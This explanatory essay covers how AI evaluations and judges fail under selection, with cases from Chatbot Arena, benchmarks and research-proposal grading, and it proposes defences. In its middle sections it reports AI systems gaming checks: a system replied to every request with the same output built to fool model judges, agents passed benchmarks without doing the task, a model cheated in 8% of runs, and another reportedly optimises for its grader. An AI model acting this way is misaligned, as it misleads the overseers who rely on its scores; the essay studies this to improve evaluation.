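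Selection also causes trouble when the judge has no blind spot and makes only random errors, because the highest scores tend to go to outputs on which it erred upwards. If quality and the judge's errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, then:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose the average quality is 5, and quality and judging error each have a variance of 1. An output that scores 8 then has an expected quality of 5 + 3 × 1/2 = 6.5, so on average half of its 3-point lead comes from judging error. If the error variance were 0.25, the expected quality would be 7.4.

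If a judge's errors are random, the output it scores highest is still likely to be better than an average one. A blind spot is more dangerous, because searching harder for high scores turns up more outputs that score well because the judge misses their flaws. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

### User votes and the Llama 4 case

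*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many unreleased models in private and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about 16 points too high. On the Arena's scale, 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 8 points, and the highest of 27 independent scores is on average two standard errors above the true value.

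LMArena, which runs the Arena, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes quickly as new users vote. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. But if the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones only halve the 16-point bias, and it takes 14,000 to bring it down to 2 points.

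Fresh votes also correct only for luck. If a company picks the version that voters like best because it is chattier or more flattering, new voters will like it too, and its score will stay high. According to The Decoder, LMArena disputes that testing more versions automatically gives an advantage. LMArena may be right about versions that barely differ, but companies have little reason to test 27 versions that are so similar.

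Llama 4 is a clear example of a model tuned to its judge. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. The Arena then added the publicly available version and changed its policy.

Companies can also train their models on data from the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%. In an experiment reported in the paper, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real, since training on users' questions should help a model answer them. But the higher score is weaker evidence of improvement on other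 kinds of work, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns of models overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclose this. Their main proposals, which would also apply to Cohere, are to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. LMArena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objects that this doesn't address the problem, because companies can still pick the version that scores best and hide the other scores.

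### Model judges and executed tests

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a system that gave every request the same irrelevant reply, designed to fool model judges. It reached top-ranked scores on three popular benchmarks, including MT-Bench. Those judges are now old, but their good agreement with people on ordinary answers had not revealed this weakness.

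A model can also learn to please a judge without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted, though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

Executed tests are hard to sway with persuasive writing, but a system can sometimes pass them without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues describe a fault in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, that gave agents access to the correct answers, so the agents' programs could pass without doing the calculation. They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing a single task.

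Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. An evaluator who saw only whether each run passed could count those runs as successes.

### Defences against selection

Hidden tests are the most common defence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. Bespoke Labs scores agents on a hidden test and plots the result beside their score on a validation set. If the validation score keeps rising while the hidden test score stalls, the agent is fitting the validation set instead of getting better at the task.

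A hidden test stops working if developers can try it as often as they like, because choosing the best of 27 hidden scores creates the same bias as choosing the best of 27 Arena scores. Hiding the questions also doesn't help if the judge has a known weakness. A model that has learned to get higher scores from a model judge by sounding confident can do the same on questions it has never seen.

Changing the judge helps protect against selecting for one judge's mistakes. A developer might use a model judge every day and keep a panel of experts for major releases. If the model judge's scores rise from one release to the next and the experts' don't, the developer has probably been selecting for the model judge's mistakes. The developer may also start adjusting the product to please the experts, so it helps to replace some panel members and tasks for each major release. Having the old and new panels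 score some of the same outputs keeps the results comparable.

Evaluators should also read the top-scoring outputs by hand. In the example with 1,000 answers, an expert who reads the twenty answers with top marks finds all ten that fooled the judge. A random sample of twenty would contain 0.2 of them on average. LMArena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can do part of this work.

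But auditing only the top scorers makes the ranking unfair, because only their scores can fall. Shen and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their study of AI code reviewers. They rechecked all 90 labels, because if they had rechecked only those a reviewer disagreed with, every correction would have favoured the reviewer. Evaluators who audit the leaders should likewise check a random sample of outputs from every other system, without telling the auditors which system produced each output.

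### Is checking easier than producing?

An audit by hand works only if the auditor can recognise a bad output. Optimists think people will often be able to, even when the system is far more capable, because checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If most work were like this, people could supervise systems much more capable than they are.

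Sceptics reply that much work isn't like this. Confirming that a safety analysis is right means looking everywhere a mistake could be, even though a single counterexample would prove it wrong. Even with code, which a reviewer can run, Shen and colleagues' best AI reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. To score a proposal or a forecast, the judge may have to predict the result of work that nobody has done.

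If someone can measure the result, a judge can keep working after systems overtake people, because the judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the system. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model decided what to try next. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the result of the best human attempt, and 24 experts supplied the human attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% of the expert's computing, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its lead could be slight or very large.

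The estimated rate of progress still depends on the measure. Leading models have doubled their ability about every three months since December 2025 according to this multiplier, but their final scores on the same tasks give a doubling time of 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

Skill at choosing which problem to work on is harder to measure. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The judging could explain part of this difference, because a critic can point to a flaw in a design, while researchers often disagree about whether a question is worth asking.

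### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge work that has no measurable result yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% on the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

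Human accuracy on these pairs was estimated using scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time, rising to 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance.

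Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because it is the best of 19 results. If 19 judges tossed coins for 92 pairs, their scores would typically range from about 40% to 60%, close to the models' actual range of 41% to 60%. The evidence of skill is stronger for Fable 5 on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where it was right 69% of the time. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to.

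In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could easily be bad luck. If Astra keeps scoring below 50%, it is favoring something that experts consistently dislike. Either way, the rerun is evidence that model judges won't automatically improve as fast as the systems they score.

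This evidence suggests that the models are probably not better judges than the researchers. If the researchers' labels were right 80% of the time and a better judge were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of pairs. Agreement near 50% means that either the models' judgments or the researchers' labels are close to random. The labels are unlikely to be random because the researchers agree with one another, though they could still share a mistaken taste.

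The test may also be unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 had already filtered the proposals through several rounds of grading before people read them, which probably removed many of the flaws a model could detect. But an evaluator would face the same difficulty if AI systems wrote research proposals and submitted only the ones their own graders rated highly.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that the people and the models both had too little time. The researchers spent about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it. More time might well have helped, since in 17% of the disagreements one person had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, and 21% from differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful reading can't settle those disagreements. Carrying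 out a random sample of the proposals would show which ones produced useful results, but it would take months and luck would affect the outcomes.

### The October 2026 mathematics manuscripts

Judging can be much easier in mathematics, where a computer can check some proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs.

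Reference answers were no use for open problems, and crowdworkers couldn't have followed the arguments. Lean could check the formal proofs that came with about 325 of the papers, even if the model that wrote them is better at mathematics than any living person. People still had to compare the formal statements with the papers. If we assume an hour per paper, that would take one person about two months.

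Human referees couldn't keep up with the other 397. If each took 20 hours to check, again an illustrative figure, the work would occupy four people full-time for a year. A model judge could read them all in a day and suggest which to check first, but its approval would be much weaker evidence than a formal proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error rate can't be estimated from those three, since nobody could have read the rest properly in a day. Lean would reject a proof step with the wrong sign, but it can't show which of the 372 problems were worth solving. A funder choosing what to support next would still need the kind of judgement that TASTE measures.

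### Judges that combine people and models

If people can't keep up and models can't be trusted alone, they could judge together. A model might search an output for possible mistakes and leave a person to check each one. Shen and colleagues' results offer some support for this. When their AI reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the failing test had exposed, according to other models that classified the reviews. A programmer could check a named defect much faster than a whole patch. But when the reviewers accepted a wrong patch, a programmer relying on them would have had nothing to check.

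In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. So people can judge well with help from models that know more than they do, at least when the debaters can quote from a text. The comparison doesn't show that people judging a debate were more accurate than a model that read the story and answered by itself.

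*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from other fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks, which include most judging. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are mostly much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed.

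In AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, raises another doubt about a planned judge of this kind. She compares AI evaluation to drug testing, where researchers test a medicine for a particular illness and dose. By the same reasoning, an AI-human pair that judges code well may judge medical advice poorly, so evaluators would have to test it on each.

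To show that a person working with a model judges better than either alone, evaluators need to randomly assign the same kinds of output to a person, a model and a pair. They also need correct verdicts from an independent source, such as formal proofs, planted errors or later outcomes. In OpenAI's audits of SWE-Bench Pro, supervised agents produced one count of broken tasks and engineers produced another, but there was no independent count to show which was more accurate.

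The pair should also beat a simple rule that needs no teamwork, such as rejecting an output if either judge rejects it. Suppose an expert catches 60% of bad outputs and a model catches 55%:

| Judge | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 60% | 10% |
| Model alone | 55% | 9% |
| Reject if either does, with independent errors | 82% | 18% |
| Reject if either does, with overlapping errors | 60% | 10% |
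| Expert always follows the model | 55% | 9% |

If an expert and a model judge make independent errors, rejecting every output that either one flags catches far more bad outputs than a single judge does, but also rejects nearly twice as many good ones, so evaluators have to report both rates. If the expert defers to the model, the pair is no better than the model alone and costs much more. Evaluators can test for deference by including outputs on which the model is confidently wrong and measuring how often the expert overrules it.

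Evaluators can already test how well non-experts judge when paired with a model, by using work that experts still understand and having those experts establish the right answers. The test should include some outputs that the model judge scored highly, because developers will select for those. Evaluators should also repeat the test with each new model, because a person who improves a weaker model's verdicts may worsen those of a model that judges better than they do.
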